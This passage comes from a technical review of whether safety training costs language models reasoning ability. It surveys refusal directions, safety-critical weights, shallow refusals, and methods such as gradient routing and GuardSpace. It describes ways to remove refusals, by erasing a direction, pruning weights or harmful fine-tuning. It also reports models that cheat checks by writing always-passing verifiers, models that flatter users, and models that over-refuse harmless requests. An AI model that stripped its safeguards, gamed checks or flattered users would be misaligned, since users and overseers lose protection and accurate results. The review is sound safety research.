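Wen and colleagues' experiments support this reply. When they rewarded the models for being correct instead of for convincing a stand-in for human judges, accuracy improved and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. But they could do this only because both tasks came with known answers. For a legal argument or a research plan, someone would still have to judge the answer.

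Shapira and colleagues propose a smaller correction that keeps the preference reward but subtracts a penalty λ whenever an answer agrees with a false belief in the prompt. In the example above, where agreement scored one point too high, a penalty of 1 would cancel the advantage and bring the rate of agreement from 54 per cent back to 30, its level before RLHF, but no lower. They prove that the resulting policy is the closest to the ordinary RLHF solution of all those that avoid an increase in sycophancy.

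The method requires a way to tell which beliefs are false and whether an answer endorses them. If the detector misses subtle agreement, training could favour answers that flatter the user undetected. Shapira and colleagues have not trained a model with their penalty, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement signal when selecting among several answers.

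Training a model to state its confidence accurately requires a different reward, because a score for correctness alone doesn't depend on the stated confidence. One option is to subtract from that score the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Like the loss used in pretraining, this penalty is lowest on average when confidence matches accuracy. This reward would address the overconfidence that earlier studies found after preference training, but it also needs questions with known answers.

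Changing the preference data or the training settings may also help. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compares two DPO recipes by how often repeated samples all have the same meaning. This happened on 4.0 per cent of questions with the recipe for Zephyr, an earlier open chat model, and on 0.5 per cent with the recipe for Tülu 3. The loss of variety from preference training therefore varies between recipes.

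These repairs could make models less popular, at least on some questions. Suppose that 60 per cent of people prefer agreement to correction when they hold a false belief. On questions where they do, a model that has learned to correct them will lose 60 per cent of comparisons with a model that always agrees. If such questions make up 5 per cent of the total and the models are otherwise equal, the more truthful model's overall win rate will be 49.5 per cent. Most preference tests would be too small to detect that difference from 50 per cent. The drop would be larger if users who were irritated by a correction also rated the model's other answers lower. Shapira and colleagues leave to future work how much benefit their correction preserves.

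The drawback of declining to answer is more obvious, since users lose correct answers along with the mistakes. *The Alignment Tax* reports that accuracy on GSM8K rose from 84.4 to 93.2 per cent when the model answered only the half of the questions on which it was most certain. The model must therefore have been right on about 76 per cent of the questions it skipped.

Whether the remaining loss comes with the goal depends partly on what counts as a behavioural gain. If it means the answers people choose in comparisons, and they sometimes choose agreement over accuracy, no training method can deliver all of the gain without making some answers less accurate. If it means help that people would still want after learning the correct answer, the conflict comes from how developers measure the gain. Even this second definition leaves the geometric argument open, because that argument would apply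 even to a perfect reward if the model uses the same internal directions for reasoning and safe behaviour.

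## Whether safe behaviour can be separated from reasoning inside the network

Part of the tax may be unavoidable, depending on how a network stores safe behaviour. If refusing and reasoning use the same internal directions, as they partly do under the assumptions behind Young's tax rate, training one will tend to disturb the other. If they mostly use different directions, null-space projection and similar methods can prevent this. Researchers have searched open models for the parts that control refusal and tested what else those parts do. Refusal is fairly easy to isolate, but it is much less clear that the rest of safe behaviour is easy to isolate too.

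### A direction that controls refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They took the difference between each model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions, which gives one direction in activation space. The models largely stopped refusing harmful requests when the researchers erased that direction, and refused harmless ones when they added it. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that yoga could be dangerous. The method worked both on models that had been through preference training and on models that had only been fine-tuned on examples.

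Erasing the direction barely affected arithmetic. The table shows the largest model from each family.

| Model | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, direction erased | TruthfulQA, before | TruthfulQA, direction erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 32.0% | 31.3% | 47.1% | 44.7% |
| Yi 34B | 65.0% | 65.5% | 55.4% | 51.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 53.0% | 54.5% | 52.8% | 51.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 91.2% | 90.8% | 61.8% | 59.5% |
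| Qwen 72B | 75.5% | 76.3% | 56.4% | 55.0% |

TruthfulQA scores fell in every case. Arditi and colleagues point out that this test includes questions about stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to subjects models refuse to discuss.

These results show that someone can switch off a trained model's refusals without harming its arithmetic. Safety training could still have damaged the model's arithmetic, since erasing one direction afterwards would not necessarily repair the damage. The steady GSM8K scores show only that the refusal direction itself was not lowering these models' performance on maths problems, so they don't establish that developers can teach a model to refuse without harming its arithmetic.

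Refusing well also requires telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and the refusal direction doesn't seem to do that. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts that a model should decline or that it wrongly declines. The sets included hate speech, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular), and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect. The model refused more harmful requests, and more harmless ones along with them. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal.

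Recognising harm may therefore be a separate process from refusing. *Minionese* (2026) reports that Zhao and colleagues found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal, and that a model could still represent a request as harmful while a jailbreak suppressed its refusal. Recognising harm draws on general understanding. For example, recognising that killing a Linux process is harmless requires knowledge of what a Linux process is. If safety shares anything with reasoning, it is more likely to be this understanding than refusal.

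### Weights that matter for safety

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the weights responsible for safe behaviour in two Llama 2 chat models. One of their methods scores each weight by multiplying it by the gradient of the loss and ignoring the sign. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 scores 0.1, which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. They scored every weight once on refusals of harmful requests and once on ordinary instructions, then selected the weights that scored high on refusals but not on ordinary instructions.

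In the 7-billion-parameter model, removing less than 3 per cent of the weights in this way raised the attack success rate to nearly 100 per cent. Average accuracy on six language and common-sense tests fell from 58 per cent but stayed above 50 per cent. Guessing would score about 37.5 per cent, so the model kept less of its ability than a score above 50 per cent might suggest. A second method, which removed directions instead of individual weights, separated safety from accuracy more cleanly. In one case, accuracy stayed at 58 per cent while the attack success rate rose to 71 per cent in ordinary use and above 90 per cent under two kinds of attack.

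Wei and colleagues could separate safety from general ability only after excluding the parts of the network that general ability depends on. When they removed the highest-scoring safety weights without this step, average accuracy fell to about 35 per cent, no better than guessing. Removing only the most important direction for safety in each weight matrix lowered it to 38 per cent. The parts of the network that contribute most to refusals are therefore also essential for ordinary language. Wei and colleagues isolated the smaller set of safety-related parts left after the exclusion, and their six tests don't show whether multi-step reasoning depends on those parts.

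The overlap was smaller in the MLP blocks than in the attention layers. This fits the success of rank-1 LoRA in MLP blocks, though Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that adding the attention layers made little difference.

Wei and colleagues also froze the weights they had identified as safety-critical and fine-tuned the rest of the model on harmless instructions. With 100 training examples, the attack success rate reached 94 per cent whether they froze none of the weights or 48 per cent of them. The model's safety evidently depended on other weights too, because training those was enough to undo it.

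### Do alignment directions carry only safety?

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether the weight changes from alignment training define a region that is specific to safety. They used five Llama and Qwen models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. The main experiment had four steps:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from the aligned model's weights. Split the difference into independent directions and rank them by strength.
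2. Train the aligned model further, either on 20,000 maths problems or on 4,000 harmful questions with harmful answers.
3. Project each new update onto the strongest alignment directions, and add only that part to the aligned model.
4. Repeat the third step with randomly chosen directions as a control.

The projection works like the one Niu and colleagues used, except that it keeps the part of an update within the alignment directions. If the update is (3, 4) and the only alignment direction is the first axis, the projection keeps (3, 0), which has 9/25, or 36 per cent, of the update's squared size. Ponkshe and colleagues call this share the energy-kept ratio.

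If the alignment directions were specific to safety, they should contain a larger share of the harmful update than of the maths update, and projecting the maths update onto them should remove most of its benefit. Neither happened. The alignment directions contained about the same share of both updates, and no more than random directions did. However, the part they contained had more effect on the model's behaviour. The table shows the results when Ponkshe and colleagues kept a quarter of the possible directions. GPT-4o mini rated harmfulness from 1 to 5 (most harmful).

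| Model | GSM8K: before / full update | GSM8K: alignment / random directions | Harmfulness: before / full update | Harmfulness: alignment / random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13% / 36% | 21% / 17% | 2.80 / 4.07 | 3.29 / 3.05 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47% / 61% | 53% / 50% | 1.55 / 2.09 | 1.80 / 1.65 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 61% / 72% | 64% / 63% | 1.47 / 2.16 | 1.71 / 1.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74% / 81% | 74% / 75% | 1.30 / 2.12 | 1.56 / 1.40 |
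| Llama 2 7B | 20% / 30% | 24% / 23% | 1.74 / 3.41 | 2.34 / 1.91 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the alignment directions are generally powerful and amplify both useful and harmful training. The results for the two smallest models fit this well. In Llama 3.2 1B, the alignment directions preserved 35 per cent of the maths gain, compared with 17 per cent for random directions, and 39 per cent of the rise in harmfulness, compared with 20 per cent.

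The larger models fit this pattern less well. In Llama 2 7B, alignment directions preserved 40 per cent of the maths gain, compared with 30 per cent for random directions. They preserved 36 per cent of the rise in harmfulness, compared with 10 per cent for random directions. Both 7-billion-parameter models and Qwen2.5 3B show this larger gap for harmfulness, which suggests that alignment directions matter somewhat more for safety than for maths. But full maths training raised these models' GSM8K accuracy by only 7 to 11 points, so an error of one point would change the preserved share of the maths gain by about 10 percentage points. The experiment is stronger evidence that safety and maths are not completely separate than that alignment directions affect them equally.

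In a second experiment, closer to a practical defence, Ponkshe and colleagues mixed harmful examples into the maths data, trained on the mixture, and removed the alignment directions from the resulting update. This reduced maths accuracy faster than removing random directions did, and reduced harmfulness at about the same rate. If harm were concentrated in the alignment directions, removing them should have made the model safer and kept most of the maths gain. The findings also held when they trained Llama 3.2 1B for safety with DPO, so they were not limited to one type of safety training.

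They then compared the main directions of the updates. Reversing the alignment change should make a model less safe, so the reversed change should resemble the harmful update if both act on the same safety region. But the harmful update overlapped most with the maths update. This may be because the harmful and maths updates started from the same aligned model and used the same kind of training.

Activations overlapped too. In some cases, prompts from two harmful datasets shared fewer main directions with each other than with maths problems. The refusal direction can still exist despite this overlap. If maths problems and harmful requests share 99 of their 100 main directions, the overlap is 99 per cent even if the remaining direction controls refusal. Ponkshe and colleagues also recorded activations at the last token the model generated, while Arditi and colleagues recorded them just before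 the answer begins.

### Regions that change with the dataset

A real safety region should be roughly the same whichever harmful requests researchers use to find it. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from *RED*, checked this for four published methods, which range from Wei and colleagues' scoring of individual weights to a search for whole layers. For each method, Li's team built ten datasets and compared the ten resulting regions. Their measure, intersection over union, divides the number of components found in all ten regions by the number found in at least one, so identical regions score 1.

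They then repeated the comparison after removing the components the same method selected for general ability. Wei and colleagues' method can score weights with either SNIP or Wanda, so it takes up two rows.

| Method and what it selects | Overlap of ten regions | Overlap without general-ability components |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP, individual weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda, individual weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
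| SafeNeuron, rows or columns of a weight matrix | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR, weights in a LoRA correction | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |
| SafeLayer, consecutive layers | Not reproduced | Not reproduced |

The drop in the last column means that much of what the ten regions shared also mattered for general ability. The components that contributed only to safety varied more between datasets.

The ten regions could share many weights despite their low overlap scores, because the score divides the number of weights common to all ten by the number that appear in any of them. Suppose each region contains 100 weights, of which 90 appear in every region and 10 appear in no other. The ten regions then share 90 weights out of 190, for a score of 0.47, whereas any two of them would score 0.82. A score of 0.17, typical of SafeNeuron without the general-ability components, could still leave up to two-thirds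 of each region common to all ten. The results therefore rule out a fixed region with clear boundaries, but the regions could still have a stable core.

The choice of data matters, though. Li and colleagues applied SafeNeuron to Llama 3 8B using ten datasets, nine of which came from one source and had almost the same average meaning. The overlap fell by 23.7 per cent when they added the dataset from the other source last, but by only 3.3 per cent when they added one of the nine similar datasets last.

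The first stage of the SafeLayer method finds a range of middle layers where the model begins to distinguish harmful from harmless requests, and the second is meant to identify the exact layers. Li and colleagues confirmed the first stage but could not reproduce the second. They present their study as a test of consistency and do not claim that the four methods never work.

### What the findings count against

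These studies are a serious problem for any method that has to locate safety behaviour in the network and treat it separately. For example, developers might try to protect a model's safety during later fine-tuning by freezing its safety weights or filtering updates through its alignment directions. Wei's, Ponkshe's and Li's results all give reason to expect such defences to miss part of the safety behaviour, interfere with useful learning, or both.

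Null-space projection protects general tasks instead, so it doesn't need to locate a safety region. It needs only a direction that is useful for safety and that those tasks don't use. Suppose a layer has 4,000 dimensions, and general tasks and harmful requests each use 3,000 of them. If they share 2,990, the overlap is 99.7 per cent, and a study of the main directions would find them thoroughly entangled. But harmful requests would still use 10 dimensions that general tasks don't. If changing the model's response to those 10 is enough to produce a refusal, the model can learn to refuse without disturbing the general tasks.

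Niu and colleagues' two chat models evidently had enough free directions. Reasoning models might have fewer, because a long chain of thought may use directions that short answers don't. The overlap studies don't settle this, since Ponkshe and colleagues measured useful learning with short maths problems and Wei and colleagues used mostly common-sense tests.

Rank-1 LoRA doesn't need a fixed safety region either, because the simple change it relies on doesn't have to be in the same place in every model or for every dataset. Several simple changes could produce the same behaviour, and which one training finds could depend on the examples. That would explain why LoRA can work despite Li and colleagues' results.

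All of this evidence also comes from models whose training did nothing to separate safety from general ability. Entanglement in these models might result from how developers trained them, in which case different training could avoid it.

### Creating separation with gradient routing

In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) introduced a method that limits each example's updates to a chosen part of the network. The model processes the example as usual, but a mask blocks some of the gradients when training works backwards to compute the update. If two weights have gradients of 2 and 3, a mask of (0, 1) turns these into 0 and 3, so only the second weight changes. Developers can limit the updates from examples of an unwanted behaviour to one part of the network, then delete that part after training.

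The developers don't have to label every unwanted example. Cloud and colleagues propose an explanation they call absorption. Once the chosen part has learned a feature from the labelled examples, it also helps to process similar unlabelled ones. That reduces the error on those examples, which weakens the training signal that would teach the rest of the network the same feature. In one experiment, they routed only the word "California" to a single dimension, and that dimension also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

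However, deleting neurons can also damage abilities that were meant to be kept. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters while routing 20 tokens related to virology to particular neurons. Deleting those neurons initially raised the loss more on ordinary web text (by 1.94) than on virology text (by 1.69). They then repaired the model with a little ordinary text and tried to restore its virology with two examples. The loss ended 0.18 above its original level on virology text and 0.03 above it on ordinary text. The method had partly separated the two subjects, but this was clear only after the repair. Cloud and colleagues accept that if two abilities depend on each other, removing one may necessarily harm the other.

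Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, adapted the method to reinforcement learning. Their version, GRAFT, is designed for rewards that a model can earn by cheating and for monitors that catch only some of the cheating:

1. Freeze the original model and add two sets of new neurons to every MLP block, one to keep and one to delete.
2. Let the model write answers with both sets switched on, and have the monitor check them.
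3. Use unflagged answers to update both sets. Use flagged answers to update only the set that will be deleted, at double strength.
4. Alongside this, train the set to be kept on a related task that offers no way to cheat, so that it learns to work on its own.
5. Delete the other set after training.

The monitor never changes the reward, so the model gains nothing by hiding its cheating.

Ward and colleagues tested this with Qwen3 8B on an arithmetic game in which the model had to write a solution and the code that checked it. The model could cheat by writing a check that always passes, by dropping the rule that it must use each number only once, or by substituting an easier problem. The monitor detected only the first kind. When the team penalised flagged answers, the model stopped writing checks that always pass but dropped the number rule in about 26 per cent of its answers. With GRAFT,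 it wrote checks that always pass in up to 38 per cent of answers before the deletion, but almost all cheating of every kind disappeared afterwards.

The model also kept what it had learned about the game. On a version where cheating was impossible, its solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training, which matched the best alternative methods. Without the routing, the model reached similar accuracy but still cheated in about 22 per cent of its answers. The deletion removed the cheating because the routing had first concentrated it in one place.

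This is the best evidence so far that training can separate an unwanted behaviour from a reasoning skill, but the skill was playing a single arithmetic game and the reward came from running code. The team also reports a test that used GRAFT with SFT to train a 32-billion-parameter model on coding tasks. The trained model never cheated, even when the prompt encouraged it, and solved as many tasks as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

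In RLHF, the most natural use of GRAFT would be to reduce sycophancy. A detector could flag answers that agree with a user's mistake, and training could route the updates from those answers to neurons that developers will later delete. If the detector misses some flattery, GRAFT might still work better than the penalty Shapira and colleagues propose. Refusals are harder because developers want to keep them. Developers would have to route the side effects of refusal training to those neurons instead, and side effects are difficult to label before they appear.

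### Controlling a direction during training

Two other methods change the model's activations during training, and the gradients adjust as a result. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues proposed one of them in 2025 in their work on persona vectors, which are directions in the model's activations that correspond to character traits such as sycophancy. Developers find the vector for a trait by subtracting the average activations for answers without the trait from those for answers with it. They add the vector to the model's activations during training and stop adding it afterwards.

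Pushing a model towards an unwanted trait during training can prevent the model from acquiring it. Suppose that fitting the training data requires a shift of 1 along the sycophancy direction. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to produce that shift. If the added vector already supplies it, training adjusts the weights little in that direction, and the shift disappears when developers remove the vector.

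Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead erases the unwanted direction from the activations throughout training. Changes along that direction then don't affect the model's output, so they can't reduce the loss, and the model has to fit the data another way. Developers stop erasing the direction once training ends. The damage to general ability should depend on what else the model uses the direction for, because the erasure also keeps training from using it for anything helpful.

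Ward and colleagues used the first method as a baseline, with a vector for cheating. It reduced cheating but did not eliminate it, and the model solved fewer problems than with GRAFT. They did not test concept ablation fine-tuning. Both methods rely on the assumption that one or a few directions capture the unwanted behaviour. That is plausible for a simple habit such as refusing, but Ponkshe and colleagues' results suggest that the assumption will often be wrong for safety as a whole.

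### A result that would decide the question

Existing studies measure overlap or remove a behaviour after training, so they do not directly test whether a model can acquire safe behaviour without losing its reasoning. A more decisive experiment would start with a reasoning model that clearly loses accuracy during ordinary reinforcement learning for safety. Researchers would train one group of copies with updates that avoid the directions used in long chains of thought, and a control group with updates that avoid the same number of random directions. They would then compare the groups' reasoning accuracy at several levels of safety, with equal over-refusal and enough seeds to measure the variation between runs.

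If the first group kept its accuracy at every level of safety and the control group did not, safe behaviour and reasoning would be separable in practice, no matter how much their main directions overlap. If both groups lost the same amount of accuracy, the choice of directions would not protect reasoning.

If some reasoning losses remained, the kinds of problems affected would also help explain them. If safe behaviour and reasoning rely on the same knowledge, a model should get worse at problems that resemble the requests it learns to refuse, such as the chemistry and biology questions in GPQA, but not at competition maths. Similar losses on AIME would be much harder to attribute to the goal of safe behaviour, since recognising a dangerous request has little obvious connection with solving a geometry problem.

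## Whether a narrow change lasts

A training update can leave reasoning intact because it teaches the model very little. Suppose a model learns to begin its answers to harmful requests with a refusal and otherwise stays the same. Its maths scores would hardly change, and it would pass a basic safety test. But the refusals might fail under attack, or disappear the next time someone fine-tuned the model, in which case the safety tax would be low partly because the model had gained little safety.

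The four views have different implications for whether a narrow change lasts. If the damage to reasoning comes from where the weights move, a small update could still last, because refusing is a simple behaviour. If it comes from misplaced credit or from the training data, durability should depend on which parts of an answer the training covers. If some of the damage is inherent in the goal of making a model safe, making safety more durable should weaken reasoning further.

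A narrow change to a model's weights can have a broad effect on its text. For example, a rank-1 LoRA update moves each trained matrix in a single direction, but it can affect every token the model writes. Conversely, training all the weights can leave the model's behaviour almost unchanged after the opening words of an answer.

### Refusals that depend on the opening words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens of an answer. They compared two chat models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B IT, with their base models:

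1. Take the 330 harmful requests in HEx-PHI, a safety benchmark, and pair each with a harmful answer from another model.
2. At each position in that answer, give the chat model and its base model the same text up to that point.
3. Compute the KL divergence between their probabilities for the next token.

The chat models' next-token predictions differed greatly from their base models' over the first few tokens of a harmful answer, but were similar after that.

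The opening words also had a large effect on models with no safety training. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the requests, but to 2.1 per cent when the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent. The base models had learned in pretraining that text beginning with a refusal usually continues as one.

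Safety training can produce a good score by changing very little. Suppose a model starts to comply with a harmful request 90 per cent of the time and, once it has started, carries on 90 per cent of the time. It then gives a full harmful answer 81 per cent of the time. If training cuts the chance of starting to 1 per cent and leaves the chance of carrying on at 90 per cent, the model gives a full harmful answer less than 1 per cent of the time.

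Ordinary training data does little to change the model further. People writing SFT examples don't write answers that begin by helping and then refuse. In RLHF, the reward model scores answers the policy writes. A policy that refuses from the first word almost never writes a harmful opening, so RLHF rarely trains it to recover from one.

This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' theory that, among policies that earn full reward, reinforcement learning tends towards the one closest to the starting model. If a model can earn full reward by refusing at the first token, changing how it would continue a harmful opening would not increase the reward. The tendency that protects old abilities may therefore also favour safety changes limited to the first few tokens.

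Shallow safety can be avoided, though. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers in three models. Between token positions 20 and 100, the average suppression was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with a version of DPO that trains in stages.

Making safety hold deeper into an answer may not require teaching the model much about harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the signal of harm in a model's internal state gets clearer as a harmful answer gets longer. The signal is strongest at the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn, which the researchers inserted partway through the answer. If the model already recognises the harm, training mainly has to connect that recognition to a refusal.

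### Teaching a model to recover

Qi's team tried to deepen the safety of Llama 2 7B Chat with what they call recovery examples. They used 256 harmful requests. Half the time, they trained the model to refuse immediately. Otherwise, they gave it between 1 and 100 tokens of a harmful answer and trained it to refuse from there. The loss covered only the refusal, so the model didn't learn to write the harmful part.

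They mixed these with ordinary instructions, paired with the model's own answers from before the new training, and gave the ordinary examples 80 per cent of the weight in the loss. Afterwards, the model's divergence from its base model extended much further into harmful answers. The success rate of attacks that exploit shallow safety fell from between 42 and 57 per cent, depending on the setting, to between 3 and 5 per cent. On HEx-PHI, the success rates of two other kinds of attack fell from 36.5 to 18.4 per cent and from 54.9 to 11.3 per cent.

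The effect on general ability was small, with the model's win rate on AlpacaEval falling from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent. AlpacaEval tests instruction-following and is a poor measure of multi-step reasoning, so the result doesn't show whether a reasoning model could learn to recover with as little loss of ability. The ordinary examples may also be a large part of why the model kept its general ability.

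The model given deeper training also lost less safety than the original when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned both on harmless data, but it remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data.

### How ordinary fine-tuning weakens safety

Developers often fine-tune a finished chat model for a particular job, and this can make it less safe even when the new data contains nothing harmful. If the opening words carry most of the safety, protecting them should prevent much of the loss. Qi's team tested this by multiplying the gradient for each token by

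w = 2 / (1 + (p_new / p_old)^β)

Here p_old is the probability that the original chat model gave to the training token, and p_new is its current probability. When p_new is twice p_old, w is 0.4 if β is 2, and 0.97 if β is 0.1. The team set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, which made the opening of an answer much harder to change than the rest.

Before fine-tuning, Llama gave harmful answers to 1.5 per cent of harmful requests and Gemma to 1.8 per cent. Each cell below shows the result first after standard fine-tuning, then after fine-tuning with the opening protected. The task score is accuracy for GSM8K and overlap with a reference answer for the other two tasks.

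| Model and new task | Harmful answers | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, summarising dialogue | 23.4% / 3.2% | 51.7 / 50.1 |
| Llama, writing database queries | 15.4% / 3.2% | 99.1 / 98.5 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 3.3% / 2.0% | 41.7 / 37.4 |
| Gemma, summarising dialogue | 2.0% / 2.4% | 51.5 / 51.9 |
| Gemma, writing database queries | 2.8% / 2.4% | 99.2 / 98.6 |
| Gemma, GSM8K | 2.9% / 1.7% | 63.3 / 63.6 |

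Protection worked well for Llama on summaries and database queries. On GSM8K, it reduced the accuracy gain by about a quarter while preventing a very small loss of safety. Standard fine-tuning had barely weakened Gemma's safety, so there was little to regain.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that such losses follow from the geometry of gradient descent. They assume that safety depends strongly on a few directions in the weights and hardly at all on the rest. The gradient for an unrelated task may start at right angles to those few directions, but it can turn towards them as the weights change.

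An example with two weights, x and y, shows how this can happen. Suppose safety depends only on x, and the loss on the new task is −y − xy. Both weights start at zero, where changing x alone doesn't affect the loss, so the first small training step changes only y. Once y has grown, raising x lowers the loss too. After a short training time t, y is about t and x is about t²/2. The damage to safety grows with the square of x, and so with t⁴, which means that doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16.

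The paper proves a lower bound of this form for the early part of training, provided the gradient turns towards the sensitive directions. Its main experiments confirm that a few directions dominate the sensitivity of safe answers, but they don't measure the t⁴ curve.

Springer and colleagues also conclude that null-space projection can't protect safety for long, but their theorem describes training without a projection. In the two-weight example, removing the x part of every update would keep x at zero permanently. Projection fails only if the sensitive directions change during training and the developers don't update the projection. This is a reasonable worry, but Springer and colleagues' experiments don't include a null-space defence. The worry applies equally to Niu and colleagues' projection, which protects general ability.

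In these tests, the damage varied widely. A separate model rated each model's answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. After training on 100 GSM8K problems, Qwen3 1.7B's average rose from 1.24 to 3.42 with full training and 3.63 with LoRA. Llama 3.2 3B's average went from 1.11 to 1.38 with full training and 1.10 with LoRA. The paper states that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but this Llama LoRA run and another LoRA run on dialogue summaries did not.

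Springer's team also scored how far each finished update lay along the sensitive directions. For full training, the score mostly distinguished the datasets that badly weakened safety from the others. It didn't for LoRA, so it is less useful for judging whether a low-rank change will last.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) attributes the failure to changes in the late MLP blocks. Harmless fine-tuning leaves the model's internal representation of safety in place, but these changes disrupt the way it triggers a refusal. Together with the evidence that models detect harm deep into an answer, this suggests that a model's ability to recognise harm is more robust than its ability to act on it.

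### GuardSpace

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, introduced GuardSpace, a null-space method for protecting safety during later fine-tuning. They presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. It reverses what Niu's team did, recording the model's inputs on harmful requests and then limiting how training on a useful task can change the weights:

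1. Run 520 harmful prompts through the safe model and record the inputs to each weight matrix.
2. Use these inputs to split each matrix into components that matter more or less for its outputs on such prompts. Freeze the important ones and use the 128 least important to initialise a low-rank correction.
3. From another 520 harmful prompts, build a projection onto the directions those prompts don't use, and apply it to the correction throughout training.

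As in Niu and colleagues' method, the matrix's outputs stay the same on the prompts used to build the projection.

In its best-known result, for Llama 2 7B Chat on GSM8K, GuardSpace had a harmful score of 3.6 per cent, compared with 14.4 per cent for AsFT, the previous best method. Accuracy was 28.0 per cent, up from 26.0 per cent with AsFT. If the team used 500 test problems, as seems likely from the scores, the accuracy gain is ten problems and could be due to chance. The safety gain is much clearer. Across three tasks, the average harmful score fell from 8.13 to 2.40 per cent, the same as before fine-tuning.

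Of the 1,000 training examples behind these figures, 10 per cent were deliberately unsafe, so the figures don't describe ordinary fine-tuning. With clean GSM8K data, the harmful score was 8.8 per cent after plain LoRA, 2.4 after AsFT and 2.8 after GuardSpace. AsFT, the older method, was therefore enough for clean data, and GuardSpace did better only when the data included unsafe examples.

The projection provided nearly all the protection. Without it, the harmful score on the contaminated data rose to 52.0 per cent, while replacing the special initialisation with LoRA's usual one raised it only to 5.2 per cent. The score also stayed low through eight passes over the data with the projection unchanged, which is evidence against the claim that a fixed projection soon fails, at least over short runs. The protection also depends on how many harmful prompts are used to build the projection. With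 only 120, the score was 24.8 per cent.

GuardSpace and the protected openings preserve safety that a model already has. Neither experiment measures how much reasoning the model lost when it first became safe. The 28 per cent accuracy shows how well Llama learned GSM8K under the restriction, so it does not show that the safety tax is zero or less.

GuardSpace may also be hard to apply to reasoning models. Xue and Mirzasoleiman argue that training a model to reason usually takes longer and moves the weights further than ordinary fine-tuning, so methods that restrict how far the weights can move often don't work. This is why developers tend to add safety after reasoning, and the tax becomes a problem at that stage.

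### Training on flawed reasoning

In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to make safety more robust and keep reasoning intact in one training run. They had noticed that reasoning models tend to follow whatever reasoning they start from. When four DeepSeek models continued from 200 words written by a safer model, their average safety score rose from 44 to 64 per cent.

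The RECAP method trains a model to correct reasoning that starts badly. The training set has 5,000 prompts: 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that a cautious model might refuse, and 3,000 maths problems. About half of the harmful and harmless requests come with up to 500 words of flawed reasoning from another model. This reasoning leans towards helping with the harmful requests and refusing the harmless ones. The model being trained continues from it, and the reward depends on the final answer.

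Training uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and only the tokens that the model writes after the flawed part count towards the update, so the model doesn't learn to imitate the bad reasoning. Maths problems never come with flawed reasoning.

The table compares RECAP with SFT on STAR-1 and with DAPO on the same prompts without the flawed reasoning. All scores are percentages, and higher is better. The harmless requests are from XSTest, a set of questions that sound dangerous but aren't.

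| Model and training | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreak prompts | Harmless requests | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Llama 8B, before | 57.8 | 24.4 | 90.4 | 81.0 |
| Llama, SFT on STAR-1 | 77.0 | 75.5 | 78.4 | 81.8 |
| Llama, DAPO | 96.8 | 72.9 | 78.0 | 82.2 |
| Llama, RECAP | 99.7 | 88.8 | 91.9 | 83.6 |
| DeepSeek Qwen 14B, before | 68.7 | 34.4 | 96.0 | 86.4 |
| Qwen, SFT on STAR-1 | 82.7 | 74.5 | 86.4 | 87.2 |
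| Qwen, DAPO | 99.0 | 77.6 | 96.8 | 88.8 |
| Qwen, RECAP | 99.0 | 91.7 | 96.8 | 90.0 |

RECAP made both models much more resistant to jailbreaks than DAPO did. On maths tests, both models matched their original AIME scores and gained two or three points on GSM8K. This is evidence that more robust safety doesn't have to weaken reasoning.

However, it doesn't show that the safety training left the models' reasoning undamaged. Three-fifths of the prompts were maths problems, which should have improved the models' maths scores anyway. A run on the maths prompts alone would show how much of that improvement the safety training took away. The comparison with DAPO is fairer, because both methods used the same prompts, but RECAP's lead on MATH was only six or seven problems out of 500.

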